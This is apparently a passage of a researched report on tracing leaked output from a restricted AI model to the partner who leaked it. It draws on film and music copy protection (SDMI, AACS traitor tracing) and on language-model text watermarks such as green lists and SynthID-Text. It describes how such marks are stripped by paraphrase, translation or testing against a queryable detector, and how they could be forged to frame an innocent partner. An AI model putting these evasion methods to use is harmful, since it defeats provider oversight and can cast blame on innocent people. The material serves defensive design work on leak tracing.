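A 1,000-word vulnerability report has far less room for a watermark. If the provider can find one harmless choice every ten words, such as "I am" or "I'm", the report has 100 positions. That is plenty to identify a single leaker, since eight positions can distinguish 200 partners and the other 92 can guard against errors. Withstanding five colluders would take about 480 such reports with Tardos's original code, or at least 24 with the constant of 4.93. Even if the provider accepts a 1% total risk of a false accusation instead of one in a million, withstanding two colluders takes about 195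 positions, nearly twice what the report has. A dozen lines of attack code might contain three or four positions, too few to identify even one leaker among 200 partners.

When reports leak in bulk, the provider can add up scores across them, as long as the same people leaked all of them. A very long document sent to every partner would also work. At one position per ten words, a 50,000-word document would provide 5,000 positions. With the code that is five times shorter than the original, that would be enough to withstand about three colluders.

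The marking assumption is a bigger problem for text than code length. Altering every part of a film at random ruins it, but a report is just as useful after another language model rewrites it. The rewriting changes positions where the colluders' copies agree as well as those where they differ. A single leaker can do this without comparing copies, and no code, however long, protects against a rewrite that removes all the marks. Innocent partners would still be safe from false accusation, since a thoroughly rewritten text matches their marks no better than anyone else's.

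Partners who ask a model their own questions also receive different text, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the marks. Some watermarks for language models therefore use codes like Tardos's to steer the model's word choices as it generates text.

The number of colluders to plan for depends on how easily someone can get two copies. A contractor who works for two banks, or a security researcher with both an individual approval and an employer's account, can compare two copies without an accomplice. Two is therefore the smallest number worth planning for, and a 1,000-word report is too short to protect against even that many.

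## Copy protection that failed: the SDMI challenge and AACS

Only the film studios needed to read the marks on Oscar screeners, so they could keep the detector to themselves. In 2000 the music industry tried something harder, a watermark that every portable music player would have to detect. The year before, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade body, had brought together music and technology companies as the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI). SDMI players were not supposed to play marked songs that someone had compressed, as people did before sharing music online.

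### The SDMI challenge

From September 15 to October 8, 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks, and offered $10,000 for each. For each watermark, entrants got an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a second song that was also marked. They had to make the second song's mark undetectable without changing how the song sounded. An online checker, called an oracle, showed whether an attempt had worked.

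A group led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, announced that it had defeated all four watermarks. The Register (2000) covered the announcement on October 24, about two weeks after the challenge closed. The group gave up any claim to the prize because winners had to sign away the right to discuss their findings.

SDMI's director disputed this in November, saying that three of the six technologies had survived 447 submissions and that two attacks had succeeded, though the judges couldn't repeat one of them on other music, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). eWeek's *Sound Hack?* reported the official result as one technology broken out of six.

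SDMI and the researchers were partly measuring different things. SDMI reasonably wanted attacks that worked on many songs and left the sound intact to trained listeners. Craver, McGregor and colleagues concede in their paper, *Reading Between the Lines*, that people still disputed the sound quality of some of their results. But SDMI's listeners had accepted the quality of the group's attacks on one of the watermarks, and the oracles had confirmed that all four marks could no longer be detected. The group also had only three weeks and three files per watermark, less than a pirate with a real player would have had. The evidence favours the researchers on whether pirates could remove the marks, which was the question that mattered to the record labels.

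SDMI had published nothing about how the marks worked. Craver and colleagues compared marked and unmarked copies of the same song, learned enough about one of the marks to search for a patent, and found one that described the scheme. The patent belonged to a company that had become part of Verance, whose watermark was already in use on DVD-Audio discs. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know everything about it except the key. An AI provider should assume that its partners will work out how its watermark operates, and rely only on the secrecy of the key.

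The music industry then tried to use the law to keep the method secret. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) told Felten that publishing the paper "would subject your research team to enforcement actions under the DMCA", the 1998 US law against tools for getting round copy protection. Felten's team withdrew the paper from a conference later that month. In June the team, represented by EFF, sued for a ruling that it could publish. RIAA and SDMI (2001) told the judge that they had repeatedly said in public that they didn't intend to sue, which is hard to reconcile with the April letter.

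IT World Canada reported that Craver presented the paper at a security conference in Washington that August. The court dismissed the case in November, and the group chose not to appeal after the government and the RIAA gave assurances that such research could go ahead, according to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002). The threat delayed publication by about four months but did not affect pirates, who had no plans to publish.

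### Detectors that anyone can query

A detector that anyone can use makes a watermark easier to remove, because a leaker can test altered text before publishing it. Suppose a leaker has a way of altering text that removes the mark one time in ten. Without a detector, the leaker has to publish without knowing whether the mark is gone, and there is a 90% chance that the provider can still read it. With a detector, the leaker can test 20 altered versions and see which are clean. If the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. The leaker doesn't have to understand the watermark, and can also pick the clean version with the least damage to the text.

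SDMI couldn't have avoided this problem by taking its oracles offline, because a player must contain the detector to enforce the watermark, and anyone can buy a player. An AI provider that wants to trace leaks can instead run its detector on its own computers and keep the scores private.

If an accused partner doesn't trust this private detector, the provider could let an independent expert run it only on the disputed text and keep a record of every query. The partner would get an independent check of the result, and nobody could use the detector to practise evading it.

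Punishing a leaker also reveals information about a private detector. If a provider closes an account the day after a leaked report appears on a forum, the leaker learns that the mark survived. The provider can make this harder to infer by waiting or by closing several accounts at once, but any delay gives the leaker more time to use the model.

### From DVD encryption to AACS

Film companies that sell discs have a problem much like SDMI's, because the customer must own both the locked film and a player that can unlock it. DVDs used a system called CSS. Hackers broke it and spread DeCSS, a program that unlocks the discs. Film studios won a US court order barring the magazine *2600* from publishing the code, but copies were already in wide circulation. The studios couldn't repair CSS because players shared keys, so blocking a leaked key would also have blocked every honest customer whose player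 used it.

Eight companies, including Disney, IBM, Microsoft and Sony, formed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) in 2004 to protect the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray. Jin and Lotspiech (2007), in *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, describe the design, which they worked on at IBM:

1. Each player leaves the factory with its own set of secret device keys.
2. For each film, the publisher chooses a random media key, which unlocks the film indirectly.
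3. The disc carries a media key block, which contains the media key many times over, encrypted for different device keys. A player opens a copy that it has a key for.
4. If hackers extract a player's keys, the licensing body revokes them, which means that new discs contain no copy of the media key that those keys can open. The player gets meaningless data from the new discs, but still plays the old ones.

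Revoking a hacked player's keys protects only discs pressed afterward, so the keys still unlock every film already on sale.

### The key that spread across the web

In February 2007 a hacker using the name Arnezami published a processing key, a number that a player calculates on the way from its device keys to the media key. The key apparently unlocked every disc then on sale. *AACS* (2007), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why one key was enough. Every disc appeared to use the same 512 processing keys, and each player could calculate exactly one of them. The publishers could have used a different set for each film, which would have forced Arnezami to extract and publish many keys.

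AACS had a useful tracing tool, but its operators barely used it. A single published key narrowed the search for Arnezami to about 0.2% of all players, and more keys would have narrowed it further.

That spring the licensing body began sending letters to websites that displayed the key, claiming that the number itself was an illegal tool. Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, complied at first, but its users responded by filling the front page with stories that contained the key, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Digg's Battle Over DMCA* recounts. EFF counted hundreds of thousands of websites carrying the key, along with a song and numerous T-shirts. Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) pointed out that studios unable to stop people from sharing enormous film files had no hope of stopping them from sharing a 16-byte number.

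A dozen lines of attack code are longer than that, but still fit in a forum comment. An AI provider that demands the code's removal would also confirm that it is genuine and worth having. The provider would often do better to warn the maker of the vulnerable software first and send its takedown requests quietly.

The AACS licensing body then revoked the leaked keys, which inconvenienced ordinary customers. Corel, which made one of the hacked software players, told its users to install a free update or lose the ability to play high-definition discs, according to Fox News. Under the licensing agreement, AACS had to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that the first discs the leaked keys could not unlock were due in shops on May 22. On May 17 SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software,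 updated its program to unlock them. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the licensing body revoked the others.

If each revocation takes 90 days, someone with four spare keys can stay ahead for about a year. Identifying the hacked player was easier, since the licensing body could examine SlySoft's program to find out which key it used. AACS lost these exchanges mainly because the licensing body was slow to revoke the keys it had identified.

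AI providers can act much faster, because closing an account takes effect immediately and honest customers don't have to update anything. However, SlySoft's approach would also work with accounts. A group with three stolen logins can use one and save the others. Before closing the first account, the provider should look for other accounts with similar prompts, devices or working hours.

### Tracing a hacked player

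The idea behind AACS's tracing tools comes from Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor's *Tracing Traitors* (1994). They wanted to protect pay television from "traitors", subscribers who might pass on the secret keys in their decoders so that someone could build pirate copies. A single key shared by all subscribers would not reveal who the traitor was, but separate keys would require the broadcaster to encrypt each programme's key once per subscriber, which would take up too much of the signal. Chor, Fiat and Naor's solution was to give each subscriber a different combination of shared keys.

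For example, a broadcaster could create 40 groups of ten keys and give each subscriber one random key from every group. It would split the programme's key into 40 parts, one per group, and encrypt each part ten times, once with each key in its group. A working decoder would then need a key from every group, and the broadcast would carry 400 encrypted parts however many people subscribed.

Suppose three traitors pool their keys to build a pirate decoder that contains 40 keys. At least one traitor must have supplied 14 or more. An innocent subscriber would match four of the 40 on average, and would match 14 or more about once in 54,000 cases. With 200 subscribers, the chance that any innocent one matches 14 or more is under 0.4%.

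Codes like Tardos's also survive collusion, but only under the marking assumption. Jin and Lotspiech note that this assumption is obviously true for keys, since nobody can calculate a valid third key from two random ones. Because a leaker can reword a report but not a key, traitor tracing is a better model for leaked access than for leaked text. If each person at a partner has their own login, a leaked login shows whose it was.

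When the licensing body obtains a pirate player, it can also identify the keys inside by trying test discs that lock out selected keys and seeing which discs play. This is slow when the player contains many stolen sets of keys. Jin and Lotspiech (2009), in *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection*, estimated that finding 100 sets would take about 15 years at a minute per test.

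### Films that differ from player to player

When pirates post an unlocked film online, investigators have no pirate player to test. AACS therefore added sequence keys, a second kind of key that makes different players show slightly different versions of the same film.

In Jin and Lotspiech's example, the publisher picks 15 points in the film and prepares 16 variations of a two-second clip for each, all watermarked and encrypted differently. A player can unlock only one variation at each point. The publisher uses 256 of the possible combinations, chosen so that any two differ at 14 or more of the 15 points. Any two readable clips are then enough to identify the combination. The extra clips add seven and a half minutes to the data on the disc, just under the eight minutes that the studios would accept.

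Each player gets one of the 256 versions of each film, and its version changes from film to film. One pirated film narrows 4.3 billion possible players to about 17 million, a second to about 65,000, and a third to 256. A fourth can identify the player if the same one made all four copies. The clips are short because each disc has to carry every variation. A language model writes each answer separately, so its provider can mark the whole text for one recipient without using extra space.

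Jin and Lotspiech's *Hybrid Traitor Tracing* extended the scheme so that a publisher could choose, for each film, whether to trace a copy to an individual player or only to its model. Tracing to a model takes fewer films, protects customers' privacy, and suits cases where a design flaw exposes the keys of every player of that model. An AI provider can similarly choose whether to trace a leak to an organisation or to an individual user. Identifying the organisation takes less text and may be enough to start an investigation.

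### Whether the tracing worked

There doesn't appear to be a public record of AACS tracing a pirate copy to a player through sequence keys. A February 2007 post on Felten's blog reported no sightings of discs that used them and called the omission a mystery. Readers suggested explanations, such as immature production software and fear of angering customers whose players stopped working, but gave no evidence.

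The published work describes what the system could do, not how many pirates it caught. In 2009 Jin and Lotspiech wrote that the original design could handle only about 40 revocations of sequence keys under sample settings, and that each round of revocations weakened later tracing. AACS adopted their replacement, which they said had no such limit and cut the time for testing pirate players from years to hours. These figures are the designers' own calculations.

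*Analysis on AACS’ Traitor Tracing Against Mix-and-Match Attacks*, by Zhu, Feng and colleagues, found that colluders could cause a false accusation in a simplified version of the scheme. If they knew how the publisher assigned versions to players, they could mix their own versions to make an innocent player the best match, however many films the investigators collected. The result assumes that investigators accuse the player with the highest score. Jin and Lotspiech had written that AACS used a different method, so real AACS investigations may not have had this weakness. An AI provider should still keep its assignment of marks to partners secret and random, as Tardos's code requires.

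Princeton CITP's *AACS*, an earlier post in the blog's series, argued that sequence keys wouldn't help much against smart attackers. Its analysis already assumed that the licensing body would identify any player that pirates used heavily. SlySoft's spare key, which appeared a few months later, supports that view, because better tracing would not have shortened the 90-day wait.

### When one copy is enough

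In 2002 *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, made a broader argument against copy protection. It used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. The paper started from three assumptions: some recipients of a widely distributed work will be able to copy it, people will copy what interests them, and fast connections link people to one another. If all three hold, protection has to stop every capable copier, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone else. The Linux news site LWN, in *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, summarised the paper's conclusion by saying that techniques for shutting down the darknet were likely to be ineffective.

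The argument applies well to a single dangerous output, such as working attack code for an unfixed flaw. Once the code is on a forum, identifying the partner it came from doesn't undo the leak. Tracing can still prevent the next leak, as it did with Carmine Caridi, and a partner's employee who leaks habitually could do much more damage than one leaked file.

The first assumption is weaker for restricted models, because far fewer people receive the outputs. If each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking something dangerous, a film with a million buyers would leak about 100 times a year. With 3,000 users, the chance of any leak is about 26% in one year and about 78% over five years. Restricting access therefore delays leaks, but the delay shrinks as the number of users grows.

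Delaying a leak helps more with attack code from a restricted model than it did with films. People want a good film for years, but attack code loses much of its value once users install a fix, so a two-month delay may be enough to protect most of them. Attackers also have a reason not to share the code, since a public attack prompts software makers to repair the flaw. The code would then reach fewer people than a pirated film would, but the provider would also be less likely to find a copy and learn about the leak.

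The one-copy argument is much weaker for a model's capabilities. An attack on one program doesn't show how to attack another. Someone who wants the model's help with new targets needs continued access, which the provider can revoke, and distilling the model takes far more than one answer.

It applies again if someone steals the model itself. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run it without contacting the provider. The same is true of a student model once it has been trained on the original model's answers. The student's owner can publish its weights, and closing the accounts that supplied the answers will not affect them.

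## SynthID-Text and watermarks that name the recipient

Film studios and disc makers added marks to a finished film, but a language model's provider has to work its mark into the word choices as the model writes. Anthropic's mark identifies only Claude. Researchers have also designed marks that identify the recipient, and measured how much text these marks need and how much editing they survive.

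### Green lists

The simplest design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It repeats three steps for every token:

1. The software computes a number from the secret key and the previous token, and uses it to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ.
2. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token and then turns the scores into probabilities as usual.
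3. The model draws the next token, which determines the next pair of lists.

With δ = 2, each green token's odds relative to any red token are multiplied by about 7.4. If two words fit equally well and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time instead of 50%. A red word that had a probability of 99.99% before watermarking still appears 99.9% of the time.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without the model or the prompt. In unmarked text, a share γ of the tokens should be green by chance. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test computes

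z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation.

In a 200-token answer with γ = 0.25, chance alone gives about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the answer has 90, z is about 6.5. The usual bell-curve formula puts the probability of getting at least that many by chance at about 1 in 30 billion, but an exact count puts it at about 1 in 1.5 billion. The formula therefore exaggerates the evidence, as Fernandez and colleagues found in their tests. Either probability is far lower than a provider needs to single out one of 200 partners.

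A low-entropy answer of the same length might have only 60 green tokens, which gives a z-score of about 1.6. About 6% of unmarked texts score that high. If the provider tested the answer against 200 partners' keys, about a dozen innocent partners would match at least as well. The provider would need at least 76 green tokens to keep the total risk of a false accusation within 1%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from a small model, with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary on the green list. At a threshold of z = 4, they detected 98.4% of the marked texts and raised no false alarms. The texts they missed were mostly low-entropy. A hockey report full of times in different time zones had a z-score of 2.4, and a passage that the model had apparently memorised had a z-score of −1.1.

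This design's weakness is that it changes the model's probabilities. With δ = 2, the probability of a wrong symbol can rise from 1% to about 7% if that symbol is green and the right one is red. This might put an odd word in an essay or a bug in a program.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models, avoids this by leaving the probabilities alone and changing how the software draws from them. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with a three-round tournament:

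1. The software computes a seed from the secret key and the last four tokens.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary three random scores, each either 0 or 1.
3. It draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
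5. The four winners meet in pairs and compete on their second scores, and the last two compete on their third. The final winner becomes the next token.

The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the whole text. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The researchers used 30 rounds in most of their experiments. More rounds give more evidence per token, although each round adds less than the one before.

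Because the scores are random, they favor a word in some places and disfavor it in others. Averaged over all seeds, each word appears exactly as often as it would without the watermark. But the key stays the same between requests, so answers to a repeated question vary somewhat less than they otherwise would.

The tournament strengthens the watermark only when the competing words differ. In a single round, if two words each have a probability of 50%, the winner's average score is 0.625 instead of 0.5. If one word has 99% and the other 1%, the average is only about 0.505, because the two candidates are nearly always the same word. To reach the 1-in-20,000 standard for 200 partners, the detector would need about 240 tokens in the first case and about 150,000 in the second. Extra rounds lower both figures, but they don't help when the model has only one possible next word.

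Google tested the method on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini users' requests to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both in favour of the marked model and neither statistically significant. In a smaller test, human raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in quality. On one test model, marking slowed generation by 0.57%.

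This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark. It is weaker evidence about specialist work, since a thumbs-up is a crude measure and few chatbot users ask for exploit code. The blogger Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and he wants a tool to choose the best word every time. He describes a model that leans towards green words, which fits Kirchenbauer and colleagues' design better than SynthID-Text's tournament. An unmarked model also picks among good words at random, so SynthID-Text mostly replaces one random choice with another.

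### Who marks text today

Google marks text from the Gemini app and website, and released the SynthID-Text code in October 2024, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Anthropic uses its own version. Both companies signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content in July 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that summer that OpenAI's page on the subject listed marks for images and audio but not for text. If that is still true, a leaked report by GPT-6 Cyber carries no watermark.

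As of December, Anthropic lists 19 Claude models whose text carries the mark, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that outsiders gained access to in April, isn't on the list. For six older models, the mark may fail if the customer changes the temperature or a similar setting.

Anthropic has begun to let outsiders run its detector. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, researchers and some businesses can apply, and the company plans to widen access. This helps the public find out where a text came from, but also recreates the problem SDMI had with its public detectors. A provider that adds a recipient mark should therefore give it a separate key.

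### From the model to the partner's account

The most direct way to identify which partner a leaked text came from is to give each partner its own key and test the text against all 200 keys. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, reject this method for a service like ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users, because every check would require 180 million tests. But a computer can run 200 tests, or even 3,000 if each individual user has a key, in very little time.

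Separate keys also work fairly well when partners splice their answers together. Suppose 45% of the tokens in each partner's text are green under its own key, as in the example with 90 out of 200, and 25% are green under anyone else's. A single leaker's text then reaches the 1-in-20,000 standard at about 70 tokens on average. If two partners contribute equal shares, the spliced text needs about 280 tokens to reach that standard for either of them, and with five partners it needs about 1,800. The required length grows with the square of the number of colluders, as it does for Tardos's codes.

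The alternative is to use one system for everyone and write each partner's eight-bit number into the text. Cohen and colleagues show how to do this with any watermark that distinguishes marked blocks of text from unmarked ones. The provider creates 16 keys, one for 0 and one for 1 at each of the eight positions. Partner 101's number, for example, is 01100101. For each block of that partner's text, the software picks one of the eight positions at random and marks the block with the key for the digit there. To read the number back, the provider tests the leaked text with all 16 keys and notes which key in each pair it detects.

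Because the positions come up at random, the provider needs about 50 blocks for a 99% chance of recovering the complete number. If a block takes 100 tokens, that is 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, much longer than a typical vulnerability report. A partial number is still useful, since ten blocks reveal about six of the eight digits on average, and knowing six digits leaves at most four suspects.

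Cohen and colleagues designed their scheme so that one block is enough to show that the text came from the model, which keeps the added names from weakening ordinary detection. They also prove that the scheme still works when someone asks the model many questions and builds a text from the answers. Earlier guarantees covered only a single answer. To resist collusion, the provider replaces the plain number with a code of the kind used for films, and the amount of text required again grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of colluders.

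The proof requires a base watermark that nobody without the key can distinguish from unmarked text, however many answers they collect. Most watermarks, including the green-list design, don't meet that standard. For those, Cohen and colleagues could prove only a much weaker result, which applies when the leaked text contains nearly everything the leaker ever received from the model. They suspect that these watermarks would do better in practice, but they haven't proved it.

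### How much text a name needs

More recent schemes encode the recipient's number more densely. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) make each token carry some evidence about every bit. For each bit, the key splits the vocabulary in half, and the bit's value decides which half the software favours. Tokens on the favoured side for most bits get the largest boost. The detector recovers each bit by majority vote over the whole text.

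Most earlier schemes assign each token to a single bit. *HiMark* (2026) explains that this works poorly for long messages or short texts because each bit gets few tokens. In a 300-token text, a 32-bit message leaves about nine tokens per bit, compared with about 37 for an eight-bit message.

A provider with 200 partners might therefore prefer the shortest possible number, but short numbers make it easier to blame an innocent partner. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that most of these schemes read some message out of any text, including text that a person wrote. Researchers have usually measured accuracy only on texts they knew were marked, which hides the problem.

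| Length of the number | Possible numbers | Chance that a random reading names one of 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 78% |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.3% |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 1 in 21 million |

If the identifying number has only eight bits, the provider must first run a separate test to check whether the text is marked. With 32 bits, almost any misreading gives a number that belongs to nobody. A misread number often differs from the true one in only a bit or two, so the provider should also give partners numbers that differ in more bits than that.

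The best published results show the drawbacks of this extra length. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that the decoder can repair some wrong bits, and compares its scheme with BiMark, from 2025.

| Scheme | Message | Text length | Editing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMark, tested by Park and colleagues | 32 bits | 200 tokens | None | Whole message correct in 20.8% of texts |
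| WeaveMark | 32 bits | 200 tokens | None | Whole message correct in 89.8% |
| BiMark, tested by Park and colleagues | 16 bits | 200 tokens | 10% replaced | Whole message correct in 30.7% |
| WeaveMark | 16 bits | 200 tokens | 10% replaced | Whole message correct in 86.0% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme | 32 bits | 250–350 tokens | 10% of words replaced | 70.7% of bits correct, whole message almost never |
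| Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme | 32 bits | 250–350 tokens | Paraphrased by another model | 50.9% of bits correct |

*ArcMark* (2026) argues for judging a scheme by whether it recovers the whole message, rather than by the share of bits it gets right, because one wrong bit can change the message's meaning. If 70.7% of the bits are correct on average and the errors are independent, all 32 will be correct in about one of every 66,000 texts.

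Gloaguen and colleagues tested their own scheme and six others on edited text, found the same weakness in all of them, and called robust watermarking of this kind an open problem. Park and colleagues' results, published four months later, look much better, but the two teams tested different message lengths and probably different watermark strengths, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues' abstract also gives no false-alarm rate for unmarked text. Still, about 150 words of lightly edited prose now seems to be enough to recover a partner's number most of the time.

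A provider could add such a number to a tournament watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a version of their scheme that uses SynthID-Text, and *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work on top of existing watermarks. Anthropic could probably extend its mark in the same way.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Changing one token damages the evidence from several, because each token's seed depends on the tokens before it. With SynthID-Text's four-token window, a token counts only if it and the four before it are intact. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% of the evidence survives, and if they replace 30%, about 17% does. Because the strength of the test grows with the square root of the text's length, the provider would need about three times as much text in the first case and 35 times as much in the second to reach the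 same strength.

A one-token window preserves more of the evidence after editing than a longer one does: 81% when 10% of tokens are replaced and 49% when 30% are. But it makes the key easier for outsiders to work out.

A thorough paraphrase removes almost all of a watermark's message. After another language model paraphrased the texts, Gloaguen and colleagues recovered between 49.8% and 50.9% of the bits with the seven schemes they tested, about what guessing would give. Translation has a similar effect because it replaces every token. Anthropic lists paraphrase, translation and heavy editing among the reasons its detector may miss Claude's text.

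In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that someone can remove any watermark without knowing the method or the key if two assumptions hold. First, the person can tell whether an altered text is still a good answer to the original question. Second, they can make small changes that often preserve the text's quality, and a long series of such changes can lead to a wide variety of good answers. Tools weaker than the watermarked model can provide both abilities.

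The first assumption fits working code well, because anyone can run a program to see if it still works. It fits a vulnerability report less well, because a leaker who doesn't understand the flaw can't easily tell whether a reworded explanation is still correct. The second assumption fails when a text has only a few acceptable versions, but such a text has little room for a watermark anyway.

Cohen and colleagues accept that determined opponents with enough resources can defeat watermarks, but say that a little extra work can still make a bad actor's job much harder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that someone with an equally strong unmarked model would have no reason to use the marked one, so a leaker has to reword the text with a weaker model, which may spoil it. This argument is weaker for hacking, because finding an unknown flaw may require a restricted model, but an ordinary one can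 reword the finished report. A recipient mark is therefore most useful against people who copy and paste, such as a careless employee or someone who doesn't know the mark exists.

### Framing an innocent partner

Removing a watermark protects a leaker, but forging one can seriously harm someone else. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing among SynthID-Text's known weaknesses. A forger could use a mark that identifies only the model to make it look as if Claude had written something, but forging a mark that names the recipient could get an innocent bank expelled from the access program.

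The forger would need to learn something about the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that reconstructing every list by brute force would take 2.5 billion tokens of text, given a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a one-token window. By the same formula, a four-token window would require about 3 × 10²³ tokens, which is out of reach. These figures are for complete knowledge of the lists, but a forger who knows only the most common word combinations might still produce a convincing short text.

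Separate keys protect partners from one another, because each partner sees only text made with its own key and would need many of a rival's answers to study the rival's key. If all partners share one key and only the number differs, a partner who learned how its own number affects the text could work out the effect of any other number. Separate keys therefore seem safer for a few hundred partners, despite the extra tests they require.

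An innocent partner's mark can also end up in a leaked text without anyone forging the mark. If a bank receives a report that has already leaked and asks Mythos to translate it, the translation will carry the bank's mark, because the model chose all its words. Someone could also take a report that the bank had properly sent to a software maintainer and change a few words to make it look incriminating. If the mark can survive light editing, the altered report would still carry it.

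*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, which proposed the ledger standard, gives one reason published error rates don't cover these cases. Researchers usually define a false positive as a flag on text produced without any contact with the marked model, but a forger has had contact with it. The paper notes that nobody has yet built a watermark that is both usefully robust and unforgeable in a general sense, although its authors think one is feasible.

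Until then, the provider needs a second source of evidence, such as logs of its answers. If the leaked text carries a bank's mark but resembles no logged answer to that bank, forgery becomes a serious possibility. The provider can check this only while the logs, or hashes of the answers, still exist. After that, an accused partner could reasonably argue that a mark alone proves too little.

### Code and short findings

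Short attack code leaves few free choices for embedding a watermark, and those are often in parts that a leaker can delete. Anthropic gives the example of comments, which a program doesn't need to run.

Short factual findings have a similar problem. Suppose Mythos writes a 60-token note that names a file, a function, a line number and the missing check. The facts determine 45 of the tokens, and the model has a real choice in the other 15. With γ = 0.25, about 11 of the 45 are green by chance. If the watermark makes 12 of the other 15 green, the total is 23, compared with 15 expected in unmarked text. About 1.5% of unmarked texts would score that high, so about three innocent partners out of 200 would match as well as the partner that leaked the note.

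The provider could do better by counting only the 15 free tokens. Twelve green out of 15 happens by chance about once in 80,000 texts, which meets the 1-in-20,000 standard. To identify the free tokens, the provider must rerun its model on the leaked text, ideally with the original prompt. If it has deleted the prompt, it can still estimate how predictable each token was, but it may misjudge tokens that the prompt determined. It must also choose which tokens to count before looking at their colours, since otherwise it could pick the ones that make a partner look guilty.

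This problem may be worse with better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce their entropy further. A restricted model is by definition one of the most capable, so its text may have less room for a mark than text from the small models used in most of these experiments. Those models answered questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and there don't appear to be any published results for recipient marks on vulnerability reports or attack code.

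### Privacy, and marks that only count

Many people don't want their text to carry any mark. Han and Hashimoto report that Anthropic's watermark led to accusations of surveillance, even though the mark doesn't identify users. They argue that strong marks are partly self-defeating, because people who feel watched rewrite their text to escape detection, which makes the marks less useful to everyone.

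Their proposed watermark makes it possible to measure how much AI text is in circulation without showing who used AI. The key assigns each whole answer a colour, green or red, as if by coin toss. The software returns every green answer. It returns a red answer only some of the time, and otherwise asks the model for another and repeats the check. The parameter ε sets how often it keeps a red answer. At ε = 1 it keeps 37% of them, so about 73% of marked answers are green, compared with 50% of other texts. The model writes about 1.5 answers on average for each one returned.

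One green text is weak evidence, since half of all unmarked texts are green too. A large collection is much more informative. Since 73% of marked texts are green, if 60% of 2,000 texts are green, the share of marked ones is about (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50), or 43%.

Han and Hashimoto tested this on collections of 2,000 short texts. At ε = 1, the estimates were off by 0.4 percentage points on average over many trials, and 90% of individual estimates fell within about seven points of the average. With only 100 essays on the same topic and a weaker privacy setting, the typical error was about 11 points. Results on code were worse because the model's answers to the same problem were too similar.

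The method protects privacy by making attribution nearly impossible. Suppose a provider gave each of its 200 partners a separate key of this kind. Before the test, each partner has a 0.5% chance of being the source of a leaked text. At ε = 1, no single text can raise that chance above 3.7%. The provider would need about 70 separate leaked answers from the same partner to meet its 1-in-20,000 standard. The method suits a regulator who wants to know how many student essays or product reviews come from AI, but not a provider trying to find a leaker.

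The privacy objection is strongest for models on general sale, whose users include journalists, patients and political dissidents. Partners of a restricted model have already given the provider their names and accepted that it stores their prompts and outputs. For the first 30 days, a recipient mark would add little to what the provider already knows.

A recipient mark could reveal much more once logs expire, because it stays in the text for as long as someone keeps a copy. A security researcher who reports a flaw anonymously may not want the provider, or a court that orders it to run the test, to be able to identify them years later. Anthropic has also told its customers that nobody can trace its watermark to a person or organisation, so it would have to withdraw that assurance for Mythos partners before adding recipient marks. As a compromise, it could give each partner a new key every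 month and delete the old keys after a year, by which time most leaks would probably have surfaced. Nobody could then use the marks in older reports to identify a partner.

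## The Miqu leak and identifying a model from its answers

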